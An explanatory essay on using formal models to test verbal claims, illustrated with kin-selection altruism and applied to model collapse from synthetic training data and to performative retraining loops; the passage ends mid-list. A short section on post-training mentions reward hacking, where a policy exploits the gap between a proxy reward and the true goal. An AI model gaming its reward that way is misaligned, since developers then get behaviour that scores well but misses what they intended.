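# Which disputes about AI training and deployment formal models can settle

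## What a formal model can show about a verbal claim

A formal model is a set of explicit assumptions from which a researcher derives conclusions, either with mathematics or by running a program. When the conclusions come from running the program many times, the model is a simulation. A verbal claim is a statement about how a process behaves, argued for in words without all of its assumptions written out. Debate about how training and release affect artificial intelligence (AI) systems relies largely on verbal claims. For example, people claim that models trained on the output of earlier models will degrade, or that a system optimized hard enough for a flawed score will end up worse by the standard that matters. A formal model can show whether such a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, and which quantity would reverse it if changed. Only evidence about the world can settle whether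 the assumptions hold.

Models are important in this field because many of the claims are about systems that nobody has built yet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Evolutionary biologists have had a similar problem for about a century, since most of the processes they study are too slow to watch, and one of their disputes is a good first example.

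### A dispute about altruism

In biology, altruism is behaviour that leaves the actor with fewer offspring and others with more. Natural selection should remove it unless the beneficiaries tend to carry the same gene. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton suggested that this could happen when organisms settle close to their birthplace, because their neighbours are then often relatives and even indiscriminate help often goes to kin. Biologists long assumed, often without explicit justification, that limited dispersal alone could favour altruism, as Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014) recount in *Not Just a Theory*.

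But relatives who stay close together also compete for the same places to live. Hamilton had mentioned this problem and credited J. B. S. Haldane with spotting it in 1924. Still, as the mathematician Peter Taylor observed in *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*, verbal accounts of altruism tended to consider only relatedness. Biologists therefore knew of two opposing effects but couldn't tell by verbal reasoning which was larger.

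Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, modeled a population of infinitely many patches, each with N breeding females. A female who helps loses c offspring and brings b extra offspring to the females on her patch, including herself, an average of b/N each. The mothers then die. Each daughter stays on her home patch with probability s or leaves for a distant one, and the females on each patch compete for its N breeding places.

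In the simplest version, with asexual reproduction, the gene for helping spreads if this sum is positive:

W = −c + bR − s²(b − c)R

R is the average relatedness between a mother and a random youngster from her patch, on a scale where a genetic copy counts as 1 and a stranger as 0. The first term is the helper's own loss, and the second is the gain to her neighbours' young. Verbal arguments usually included only these two terms. The third term accounts for competition. Each of the b − c extra offspring stays at home with probability s, and each one that stays takes a place from another individual, who is also a native of the patch with probability s.

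Dispersal also determines R. Two random youngsters on a patch share a mother with probability 1/N. If they have different mothers, both mothers come from that patch with probability s², and are then related by R. This gives R = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N)s²R. Substituting this into the first equation eliminates every term containing s and leaves b/N > c.

The quantity b/N is the share of the benefit that comes back to the helper, so helping spreads only when the helper herself gains more than she loses, as it would among strangers. With ten females per patch and 90% of the young staying at home, R is about 0.37. Based on relatedness alone, helping would then spread once b exceeds 2.7 times c, but with competition included, b must exceed ten times c. If only 10% stay at home, R falls to about 0.10 and the threshold is still ten.

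That result refuted the claim as people had been making it, but it did not show that altruism cannot evolve. Taylor noted that altruism can spread in the same population if the young help one another just before they disperse, because the timing of the help within the life cycle matters.

### Testing the argument, testing the assumptions

Servedio and colleagues call a model of this kind a proof-of-concept model, a deliberately simple model that tests whether the conclusion of a verbal argument follows from its assumptions. They compare it with an experiment. An experimenter checks a hypothesis by comparing its predictions with data. A theorist writes the assumptions down as mathematics, derives what follows, and compares that with what the verbal argument predicted. If the two differ, the argument in that form is wrong. Theorists often hear the question of how they would test such a model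 empirically, and the paper's answer is that the model is itself the test. Statistical models do another job, since researchers fit them to data in order to describe or predict, a contrast that Servedio draws in a short companion piece, *What are models in Evolutionary Biology For?*

Deriving a model's conclusions from its assumptions requires no data, but finding out whether the assumptions are realistic does. Where a model makes predictions about nature, checking them against data shows whether the model applies to that part of nature, which indirectly tests the assumptions.

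Not every assumption has to be realistic. Servedio and colleagues sort assumptions into three kinds and illustrate them with a 1984 model by W. R. Rice. The verbal claim behind the model was that selection acting in opposite directions in males and females can maintain sexual dimorphism, a lasting difference between the sexes.

- A *critical assumption* is part of the claim under test. In Rice's model, one variant of a gene is better for males and another for females, and the difference between the sexes comes from the population keeping both variants. If these do not match what the claim's supporters meant, the model tests some other claim. If nothing in nature supports them, the exercise has no biological meaning.
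- An *exploratory assumption* lies outside the core of the claim, and the modeller varies it to see whether it matters. Rice varied which variant masks the other in an individual that carries both, and whether the gene sits on a sex chromosome. The masking turned out to matter on a sex chromosome and to make no difference on an ordinary one.
- A *logistical assumption* is a simplification that makes the model solvable and should not change the kind of answer it gives. Rice used random mating, an infinitely large population and generations that do not overlap.

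The boundaries are less clear in practice, as the altruism case shows. Taylor's model gives every individual the same fixed chance of leaving home, which looks like a minor detail. Thirty years later, *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* (Kanwal and Gardner 2022) made that chance depend on how crowded the patch was, and the answer changed. Limited dispersal favours altruism after all if individuals leave crowded patches more readily, but works against it if they prefer crowded patches. When natural selection also shaped the dispersal rule, each patch ended up keeping the same number of young whatever its density, so the extra survivors that altruism produced all left and no longer competed with their kin.

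They ran 25 simulations of 50,000 breeders each for 20,000 generations, partly to catch errors in the algebra and partly to test whether the result depended on assuming an infinite population and vanishingly weak selection. The result held without those assumptions. They also point out that organisms from aphids to birds and mammals commonly adjust their dispersal to crowding, though some do so in the unhelpful direction.

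The word "exactly" is a second weak spot. Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, found that the cancellation is exact only if a group's effective size (roughly, the number of breeders that counts genetically) equals its head count, which is uncommon in nature. Where the effective size is smaller, altruism can evolve, and more easily when dispersal is low. None of this restores the old claim that limited dispersal is enough by itself. Later work did change the view of how often the two effects balance in real populations. That depends on how often the model's assumptions hold, which could not be learned from Taylor's derivation.

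### Four results, four effects on a disagreement

A formal model can show that the conclusion of a verbal argument does not follow from its premises. Male stalk-eyed flies have eyes on long stalks, and females prefer males with the longest. Some males also carry an X chromosome that is passed to more than its share of offspring, which leaves them with few sons. Researchers proposed that females prefer long stalks because these mark a Y chromosome that resists this effect. Servedio and colleagues report that, in a model, females with this preference did worse than females with none, so the preference would not evolve for that reason. Further modelling showed that the preference could benefit females if long stalks went together with an X chromosome that lacks the effect, and biologists later found that genetic link. When a model shows that an argument fails, people who relied on it need a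 new argument, but the conclusion may still be true.

A model may instead establish that something is possible. It is easy to tell a plausible story in which one species splits into two while its members go on meeting and mating. A model that produces the split from explicit assumptions shows that the story is at least coherent and refutes the claim that such a split cannot happen. It does not show how often this happens. Servedio and colleagues warn that a model can map the conditions under which a species splits but leave open whether that range of conditions is large or small. They consider it strikingly common to generalise beyond what a model covers.

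A result that holds only under a stated condition is usually more useful. Otto and Nuismer, for example, modeled a long-held view among biologists that conflict between species, such as parasites and their hosts, helps explain why sexual reproduction exists. They found that it does so only in particular circumstances, which are probably rather rare. The finding about crowding and dispersal is also conditional. Such results may show that two people who seemed to contradict each other had different cases in mind. They can then stop arguing about logic and check which case they are in.

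Sometimes the answer depends on a number that nobody has measured. Kanwal and Gardner give an earlier formula for the highest ratio of cost to benefit at which altruism spreads: (r − ar)/(1 − ar), where r is relatedness and a is the share of competition that is local, from 0 to 1. Suppose r is one half and helping costs 0.3 for every unit of benefit. Altruism then spreads if a is below about 0.57 and fails if a is above it. A biologist who guesses that a is 0.4 and one who guesses 0.8 will reach opposite conclusions even if they agree on every step of the reasoning, and further argument won't resolve their disagreement. Here a is the *deciding quantity*, meaning one whose value changes the answer to the disputed question. Until someone measures it, they can defend only a conditional claim, such as that altruism spreads if a is below about 0.57.

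### How developers train and release AI systems

Applying this to AI requires a rough picture of the process that the claims describe. A large AI model is a network of simple processing units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly the units affect one another, and training means adjusting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the process into stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network over weeks or months to produce a base model.

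A base model does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) prompts one with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with governors, executive orders and fragments of web pages. A model that has also had post-training, the second stage of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, the output receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward is a number used in training, and the model need not want it or know about it. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the actions are responses and the situations are prompts, so the policy is the model itself.

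For mathematics or program code, software can often produce the score by checking the answer. For most other tasks, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert breaks into three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect people's preferences between responses and train a second model to predict them, then use the second model to score the first. The resulting score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes the true reward, which developers cannot access, as R* and the proxy reward, which they train on, as R. Many of the disputes in this field arise from the gap between R* and R.

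Deployment makes a system available to the developer's own staff or to customers. Developers then collect user feedback, keep adjusting the model, and build successors. A successor may learn from synthetic data, which is generated by a program, or by distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". One generation's output therefore becomes part of the next one's training material. The debate over *model collapse* is about the effects of this reuse.

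### Pressure, selection and feedback

People in these debates often use three terms interchangeably, but they shouldn't, because the terms mean different things. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process pushes a system towards a higher score on some measure. *Selection* is a process in which variants that score better become more common. A *feedback loop* is a process whose output changes its later input.

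Claims about selection, pressure and feedback loops need different assumptions. If a company trains twenty versions of a model, tests them and builds its next product from the best one, that is selection, and testing two hundred versions would apply more pressure. Adjusting one model's weights step by step towards a higher reward also applies pressure, but there are no competing versions to choose from. If people post a model's output online and its successor trains on those pages, that is a feedback loop, even if nobody scored anything. All three can occur together, for example when users' ratings decide which version survives and that version then shapes what users come to like.

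Many models also need a measure of how far training has moved a policy, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all outcomes, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

Suppose Q is a fair coin and P is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The divergence of P from Q is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the divergence from Q is only 0.02 nats, and for one that always lands heads it is 0.69 nats. The order matters, since the divergence of Q from P is 0.51 nats. Divergences over independent flips add up, so ten flips of the 90% coin give 3.7 nats. A language model writes a response as many tokens, and small changes at each token can add up to a large divergence in the same way.

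KL divergence does not measure whether the change was an improvement. A coin doctored to land heads 90% of the time and one doctored to land *tails* 90% of the time are both 0.37 nats from fair. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to where it started, which limits how far it can exploit the proxy. Some recent training recipes omit this penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so a formal model that includes it describes only some systems.

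### The steps of a test

Testing a verbal claim about AI with a formal model takes six steps.

1. **State the claim.** Write down what is supposed to happen, to what, compared with what. "Training on AI output ruins models" could mean several things, and they need not stand or fall together.
2. **Build the smallest model that contains the claim.** The critical assumptions go in first, and anything else needs a reason to be there.
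3. **Find the deciding quantity.** Vary the numbers until the answer flips, or until it is clear that it will not.
4. **Test the simplifications.** Dispersal at a fixed rate looked harmless for years. Relaxing such assumptions one at a time, in a simulation if the algebra gives out, shows which of them carry the result.
5. **Compare the result with the claim.** A theorem about what is possible, or about one kind of agent, often gets quoted as though it covered what is likely, or every kind.
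6. **Measure.** Find out what value the deciding quantity has in real systems. With AI this can be the hardest step, because developers publish little about how they build the most advanced models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds outsiders' view most limited for the systems that companies use only internally.

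## Stating the claim exactly: training on AI output

In *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), and again in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues asked what would happen once language models had written much of the text that later models learn from. They concluded that each generation would pick up the errors of the one before and gradually represent the real data less accurately, which they called *model collapse*. The press took up the idea, and an article in *Scientific American* warned that AI-generated text is poisonous to a model in training "even in small quantities".

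Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that the conclusion depended on how data pass from one generation to the next. In most earlier studies, researchers *replaced* the data at each generation by discarding a model's training set and training the next model only on that model's output. In practice, existing internet data remain available after a model is trained. They argued that collapse does not occur if each generation's output *accumulates* alongside the original data.

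Both camps had proofs and experiments, and most of their results are compatible. The trouble was the wording of the claim "models trained on AI output collapse", which leaves open what counts as collapse, compared with what, after how long, and under which rule for gathering data.

### Eight meanings of one word

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Many of the papers gave no explicit definition, and some used several. In the list below, "error" means a model's average error on real data, and a generation is one round of training.

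1. *Catastrophic increase in error.* Performance gets much worse, quickly. Papers often leave "catastrophic" undefined.
2. *Any increase in error*, compared with training on real data alone.
3. *Diverging error.* The error grows without limit as the generations pass.
4. *Vanishing variance.* Outputs become more and more alike until the model produces only one thing.
5. *A changed scaling law.* A scaling law is the regular relationship between the amount of training data and the error. Under this definition, a model has collapsed if extra data no longer help as much as extra real data would.
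6. *Lost or blurred modes.* A mode is a cluster of similar examples. The model drops some clusters or merges them.
7. *Lost tails.* Rare cases disappear while common ones survive.
8. *Invented data.* The model starts to produce things that the real data never contain.

One experiment shows how much the definition of collapse matters. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained StyleGAN2, a network that generates pictures of faces, on a set to which they kept adding generated faces. The error, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Two teams read this result correctly but classified it differently. Alemohammad's team called it collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser's team took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

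The meaning of "collapse" can also shift within a paper. Shumailov's team defined early collapse as the loss of tails and late collapse as the merging of modes. They then fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and trained its successors on generated text. The error rose at first, fell back, and settled at 12.5% to 50% above where it began. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this result doesn't fit either of the stated definitions well, nor the definition of collapse as diverging error. Shumailov's team counted it as collapse under the eighth definition, because later generations produced text that the original model never would have.

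Schaeffer and his co-author Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the paper by Gerstgrasser's team, so they are a party to the dispute. Their list of definitions is useful whichever side is right.

### The simplest case

A very small model shows why replacing and accumulating data lead to different results. Suppose the values of some quantity vary around an unknown mean with variance σ². The first generation of the "AI model" is the average of n real values, and its error, e₁, has variance σ²/n. The model generates data by drawing new values around its own estimate, with the same variance σ².

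If researchers replace the data, the second generation averages n values drawn around the first estimate. It inherits the error e₁ and adds a new sampling error e₂ of its own. The third inherits both and adds e₃. After t generations the error is e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ, and since these errors are independent, their variances add up:

error variance with replaced data = tσ²/n

The estimate wanders away from the truth like a drunk from a lamp post, and nothing pulls it back.

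If the data accumulate, generation t averages a pool of t batches. The older batches make up (t − 1)/t of the pool, and their average is the previous estimate, mₜ₋₁. The new batch makes up the remaining 1/t. Its values were drawn around mₜ₋₁, so its average is mₜ₋₁ + eₜ. Putting the two together gives

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + eₜ/t

Each generation still adds an error, but divided by t. The variance of eₜ/t is σ²/n divided by t², so

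error variance with accumulated data = (σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets approaches π²/6, about 1.645, and never exceeds it, so the error variance stays below 1.645 times that of the first generation no matter how many generations follow.

In an intermediate case, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues credit to three researchers from the other camp, each generation discards all the old data but generates a larger new set, so that generation t trains on tn values. The variance is (σ²/n)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t), which grows without limit, though only logarithmically. A bigger training set therefore slows the drift, but the error is bounded only if the old data stay in the pool. The table gives typical errors (standard deviations) for n = 100, σ² = 1 and 100 generations.

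| Training data for generation 100 | Values in the set | Typical error | If the generations continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New values from the previous model, same number each time | 100 | 1.00 | grows without limit |
| New values from the previous model, 100 more each time | 10,000 | 0.23 | grows without limit, very slowly |
| The 100 original real values plus everything generated since | 10,000 | 0.13 | stays below 0.13 |
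| Real values only | 10,000 | 0.01 | falls towards zero |

The first generation, with its 100 real values, had a typical error of 0.10. Accumulation therefore counts as collapse if the term means "any increase in error", but not if it means "diverging error". Accumulation does far worse than the last row, since 10,000 real values would have given an error about thirteen times smaller. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) expresses the same limit as an efficiency of at least 60%. In this example, the pool of 10,000 values is worth about 61 real ones, so adding the 9,900 generated values made the estimate slightly worse.

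This calculation holds the spread of the data fixed. Shumailov's team proved a version in which each generation also estimates the spread. Under replacement, the spread then shrinks towards zero while the expected squared error still grows without limit. Schaeffer's team attribute that growth entirely to drift in the mean, not to the vanishing tails that readers would expect from the definitions. In nearly every run, the mean settles at some wrong value because it can hardly move once the spread has shrunk to almost nothing. The expected error, which averages over all runs, keeps growing because of a few runs in which the spread happened to widen.

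### From averages to neural networks

Gerstgrasser's team proved the π²/6 limit for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Dey and Donoho extended it to a large family of standard statistical models, provided that each generation has plenty of data. Their proof assumes that the model has the right form, so that fitting it to enough real data would recover the truth. That assumption isn't guaranteed to hold for a neural network trained on web text, so claims about such networks have to rely more on experiments.

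Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of stories in very simple English. With replacement, the error rose from one generation to the next, and by the eighth a model produced words like "possibilitant". With accumulation, the error stayed level or fell. In the intermediate case, with larger and larger sets of purely generated stories, the models still got worse, but more slowly. These results match the order of the rows in the table.

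Their other experiments fit the formula less closely. In a network that generates the shapes of molecules, replacement caused nearly all the damage in the first generation trained on generated data, but under the formula the error rises steadily. In a network that generates faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. By the lost-tails definition, this is collapse with accumulated data, although the paper is best known for showing that accumulation prevents collapse.

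GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in TinyStories. In these studies, "real" means drawn from the distribution on which the researchers test the model. The studies measure how far a chain of models drifts from its starting data, whether people or models wrote that data.

### Collapse from one per cent

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reported a result that seems flatly contradictory. They found that synthetic data can cause collapse even when it makes up only 1% of the training set and the rest is real.

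Their proof concerns a single round of training, so there is no feedback loop in it. A fixed share p of the training examples is synthetic, and the synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule. The average squared gap between the wrong rule and the right one is c², and it stays the same however many examples there are. For linear regression with d inputs and n examples, where n is much larger than d, the error is roughly

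σ²d/n + p²c²

In the example of the mean, if a share p of the values comes from a source whose mean is off by c, the average of the whole set is off by pc. Squaring that gives the second term, p²c². Collecting more data in the same proportions shrinks the first term but does not change the second.

If σ = 1, c = 1 and p = 1%, the typical error can never fall below 0.01. With 10,000 values this floor hardly matters, because the sampling error is 0.01 anyway. With a million values, the error stays near 0.01, while purely real data would have brought it down to 0.001. "Collapse" here has the fifth definition, in which more data stop helping. A model can collapse in this sense without being bad, since an error of 0.01 could be far too small for anyone to notice. The floor on the squared error is p²c², so cutting the synthetic share to a tenth lowers it a hundredfold.

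The contradiction with the accumulation result mostly goes away, because the error under accumulation has a floor too. In the example the floor is about 0.13, and no amount of further generated data will lower it. When the error levels off, Dohmatob's team call it collapse because the error has stopped falling, while Gerstgrasser's team say collapse has been avoided because the error has stopped rising.

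The two models still differ in the flaw they assume in synthetic data. In the accumulation model, the data are wrong only because earlier generations had finite samples, and a larger first batch of real data would reduce that flaw. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a flaw of fixed size. Which assumption is closer to the output of an actual language model is a factual question, and the answer probably depends on the kind of error.

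Their experiments partly support the theory. Small networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits hit a plateau that disappeared only as the synthetic share of the data approached zero. A language model with 124 million parameters, trained on a mixture of original and good synthetic stories, improved more slowly as the data grew. The team expected a plateau to follow, but the experiment did not reach one. They also examined whether a developer could fix the problem by giving synthetic examples less weight. In their model, the best weight falls to zero as the data grow, which amounts to discarding the synthetic data. A developer can do that only if they can tell which examples are synthetic.

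### How much real data is enough

In the accumulation result, no real data is added after the first generation, but in practice people keep writing. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses a version in which every new batch mixes real values with values from the latest model. All the batches go into one unlabelled pool, as they would for a developer who scrapes the web and cannot tell which text people wrote. The model estimates the mean and spread of a normal distribution from the whole pool.

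They found that the estimates converge on the truth if and only if a particular sum over all rounds is infinite. Each round's term in the sum is the share of the new batch that is real data, multiplied by the fraction of the whole pool that the new batch makes up.

With batches of equal size, the new batch's fraction of the pool shrinks roughly as 1/t. If the real share is constant, the total is that share times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, so any fixed share of real data above zero is enough, even 1%. The share can even approach zero if it falls slowly enough. A share that falls as 1/ln t passes the test, but one that falls as 1/√t fails. If nobody adds real data after the first round, the total is zero. Turgeman and Tirer use "collapse" to mean a failure to converge on the truth, so the accumulation that Gerstgrasser's team called safe counts as collapse under their definition.

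Long-run convergence can be of little use to a developer who will train only ten generations. The estimate converges at the same rate as with purely real data when less than half of each batch is generated, and the rate gets steadily worse as the generated share rises above half. In the mean example, if 10% of each batch is real, the typical error after t rounds eventually shrinks as t to the power −0.1. Halving the error then takes about a thousand times as many rounds, compared with four times as many when all the data is real.

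The theorem also assumes that a model's output follows the distribution the model has learned. Developers usually alter that distribution when they generate text, using a setting called temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Values of T below one make likely outputs even more likely. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, studied repeated training with this distortion included.

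Suppose there are two possible outputs, people choose A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the temperature is 0.5. A model that has learned this split will generate about 69% A and 31% B. If each successor learns from the previous model's output, with no new human data, B eventually disappears. With equal amounts of new human and generated data, the equation that Marchi's team use settles at 75 to 25, and with ten human items for every generated one, it settles at about 61 to 39. So the model can end up permanently wrong even when half of the new data is human, whereas under Turgeman and Tirer's assumptions a far smaller share would have led it to the true distribution. The result depends on the kind of error in the synthetic data, because random errors average out as the pool grows but errors that always point the same way do not.

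Marchi and colleagues derive a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability when there are many possible outputs. To make the error shrink in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of outputs, they suggest a ratio that rises slightly faster than k to the power 2.5. If the constant of proportionality is one, a thousand outputs would mean more than 30 million human items per synthetic one, which no developer could supply.

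They describe this ratio as a minimum, but the theorem shows only that it is sufficient, and a much smaller one may be enough. Schaeffer's team had already warned against a similar reading of work by Quentin Bertrand and colleagues. That work proved only that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable under certain conditions, not that training fails without it.

### Models that train one another

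In all of these models, a single lineage learns from its own output. On the web, the output of many companies' models is mixed together, and distillation trains one model directly on another's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second learns from the first. They call a source stable if it never changes. Human data are stable, as is a model trained once on real data and never updated.

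In the paper, a model collapses if the ratio of its error to the error it would have with the same amount of real data grows without limit as the rounds go on. Under the paper's rule, every model that keeps learning but has no chain of arrows leading to it from a stable source collapses. Every model that learns from one of those models, directly or through others, also collapses.

That second step is surprising because a model can collapse even though most of its data are human. Imagine two laboratories that train only on each other's output, with 100 values per round. Their estimates drift away from the true value together, as in the replacement case. A third laboratory takes 90% of its data from people and 10% from one of these two. It inherits a tenth of their drift, which still grows without limit, but slowly. After 100 rounds the pair are off by about 1.0, and the third laboratory has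 inherited an error of about 0.1, no more than its own sampling error. The theorem describes what happens eventually and could easily be misread as a warning about next year.

Changing which models train on which in just one place can also determine whether they collapse. In one example with five models, one is fixed, the other four learn from it directly or indirectly, and none collapses. If the fixed model's owner starts updating it on the output of one of its students, the group no longer has a fixed model and all five collapse, including one that also learns from human data.

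Wu and colleagues also show that a model trained only on synthetic data need not collapse, as long as every chain behind it starts from stable sources. Loose versions of the claim still circulate. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that collapse becomes inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data, and that even a small proportion can induce it. The first statement is false in general, since a student with a sound teacher is a counterexample. The second is true under the fifth definition but misleading under the first. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) is more careful, describing collapse as a spectrum of different failures, with the outcome depending on whether data are replaced or accumulated.

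### What to write down before building anything

A claim about training on AI output is ready for a formal model once someone has specified the measured outcome, the comparison, the time span, and whether the claimed effect happens always, usually or sometimes.

The outcome should be specific enough that two people would measure it in the same way. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) show how a vague outcome can mislead in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. They trained image generators on pictures of clothing, with bags as the rare category, and added random disturbances to some of the generated pictures before reusing them. After six rounds, an automatic classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Counting bags would have missed this decline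 because the classifier was labelling disturbed pictures of other clothes as bags.

Zhang and colleagues avoided that by setting the terms in advance. In their main experiments, a run fails if, after exactly six rounds, the share of typical examples is below half of its share in the real data. They asked which mixtures of real and generated data keep the chance of failure under 20%, and they fixed their forecasts before running the full chains that would test them. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, but a reader who prefers 60% can at least see what would change. For example, a run that ended at 57% of the real share would fail instead of passing.

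An error of 0.13 is slightly higher than the first generation's, much higher than the error from the same amount of real data, and much lower than the error under replacement (see the table above). A critic and a defender of synthetic data can therefore each choose a baseline that supports their position.

A claim that a model will collapse can be true but irrelevant if the collapse takes too long. Shumailov's team also studied a model whose output is one of a fixed list of items, such as words. Each generation draws D items at random from its predecessor and uses their frequencies as its new probabilities. An item missing from one draw can never come back, so eventually only one item is left. Evolutionary biologists call this process genetic drift. Total collapse is certain, but Schaeffer and colleagues note that the expected number of generations it takes is proportional to D times the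 entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of how varied it is. With something like a quadrillion words of public text, developers could train trillions of models before seeing it begin. Rare items can vanish much sooner. If a word makes up one millionth of the text and each generation draws a million words, it has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation. So in the same simulation, "the model collapses" can be true after one generation if collapse means losing rare items, but only after trillions if it means losing all variation.

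One example is enough to show that synthetic data can cause collapse, but the general claim that "synthetic data cause collapse" requires far more. A theorem about the expected error may mostly reflect a few extreme runs. If a condition guarantees safety, models that fail to meet it may still be either safe or unsafe.

Stated exactly, the original worry becomes several claims. One is that if each generation of a language model trains from scratch on the same amount of text, all of it produced by the previous generation, its average error on the original text will keep rising above the first generation's. Another is that if AI-generated text accumulates on the web alongside human text, and developers train on all of it without sorting, uncommon dialects will lose half their share of the models' output within five generations. There is good evidence for the first claim. The second is a reasonable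 fear, but none of these theorems settles it.

### What is settled, and what depends on the data

The logical part of the dispute is largely settled. When the training data are repeatedly replaced with a same-sized sample of the latest model's output, the error grows without limit in a wide range of standard statistical models, and small neural networks also get worse. If the original data stay in the pool and the only flaw in the synthetic data is sampling error, the error levels off. If the synthetic data have a constant flaw, the error cannot fall below a certain level, however much data of the same mixture is added. These results follow from their assumptions and do not conflict.

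Pure replacement is a poor description of how companies gather data for pre-training. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that training sets have been growing, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for the third, and that real data remain available alongside synthetic data. They conclude that runaway error is unlikely. They expect models to lose some rare material but cannot say how much or how fast, and they leave open whether scaling laws will change.

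Accumulation is not an exact description either. A developer with a limited budget trains on a selection from the pool, a case Dey and Donoho could only simulate. Over 100 generations the error seemed to level off somewhat above the π²/6 limit, but they could not tell whether it had stopped growing or was still rising slowly. People also tend to post the outputs they like, and developers filter what they collect, so the synthetic text they train on is not the random sample that most of the proofs assume. Filtering could remove the flaws or add a consistent slant. The human text may also change if AI systems alter how people write.

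Whether the remaining fears are justified therefore depends on facts about data collection. The most useful facts would be the share of new text that people still write, whether the errors in generated text average out or all skew in the same direction, and which models are trained on which other models' output. Outsiders can estimate the first by sampling the web, though unreliable detection of AI text limits the accuracy of their estimates. The information about the other two is mostly in companies' own records of their training data.

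## Building the smallest model: retraining on influenced data

Training data can also change because people react to a deployed system. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives two examples. A video platform displays the videos with the longest predicted watch times more prominently, so visitors watch them for longer. A navigation app recommends a clear road, and drivers jam it. When a prediction changes the outcome it is about, this is called *performativity*. Developers usually respond by retraining, which means fitting the system to recent data and releasing the new version.

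Some people expect repeated retraining to become a runaway process, because each version learns from behaviour that the last version caused. Others expect fresh data to correct the system's mistakes. A one-equation model is enough to show when each side is right.

### One equation

Suppose visitors would watch a video for 10 minutes on average without any promotion, and each minute of predicted watch time adds ε minutes by moving the video up the page. If the system predicts θ, the average outcome is 10 + εθ. Retraining sets the next prediction to that average:

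next θ = 10 + εθ

Suppose the first prediction is zero. If ε = 0.5, the next predictions are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they settle at 20, where retraining changes nothing because the outcome is 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If ε = 1.2, they are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they grow without limit. Real visitors have limited hours, so when ε = 1.2 the equation describes only the early part of the process.

The balance point is 10/(1 − ε), and each round of retraining multiplies the gap between the prediction and that point by ε. A value of 0.5 halves the gap, and a value of 1.2 increases it by a fifth. For the navigation app, ε is negative because a more favorable forecast makes the road worse. The predictions then alternate above and below the balance point, getting closer each time if ε is −0.5 and farther away if it is −1.2. Retraining therefore moves predictions toward the balance point when the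 absolute value of ε is below 1 and away from it when the absolute value is above 1.

The critical assumption here is that the outcome depends on the prediction. Much of machine learning theory assumes instead that the data come from a fixed distribution, which amounts to setting ε to zero. Retraining then reaches 10 in one step and stays there. This result is not evidence that retraining works, because the assumption guarantees it.

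### The general condition

Real systems have many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt extended the calculation to such systems under the name *performative prediction*. Farina and Perdomo restate the 2020 assumptions in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026). Here θ stands for all the model's parameters, and the *loss* is the penalty for error that training minimises. The result depends on three numbers.

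- *Sensitivity* (ε) limits how strongly the model influences the data. If the parameters move by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε units. The distance between two distributions is the average distance one would have to carry the probability to turn one into the other.
- *Strong convexity* (γ) is the least curvature of the loss. Plotted against the parameters, the loss curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature γ, so it has a single lowest point.
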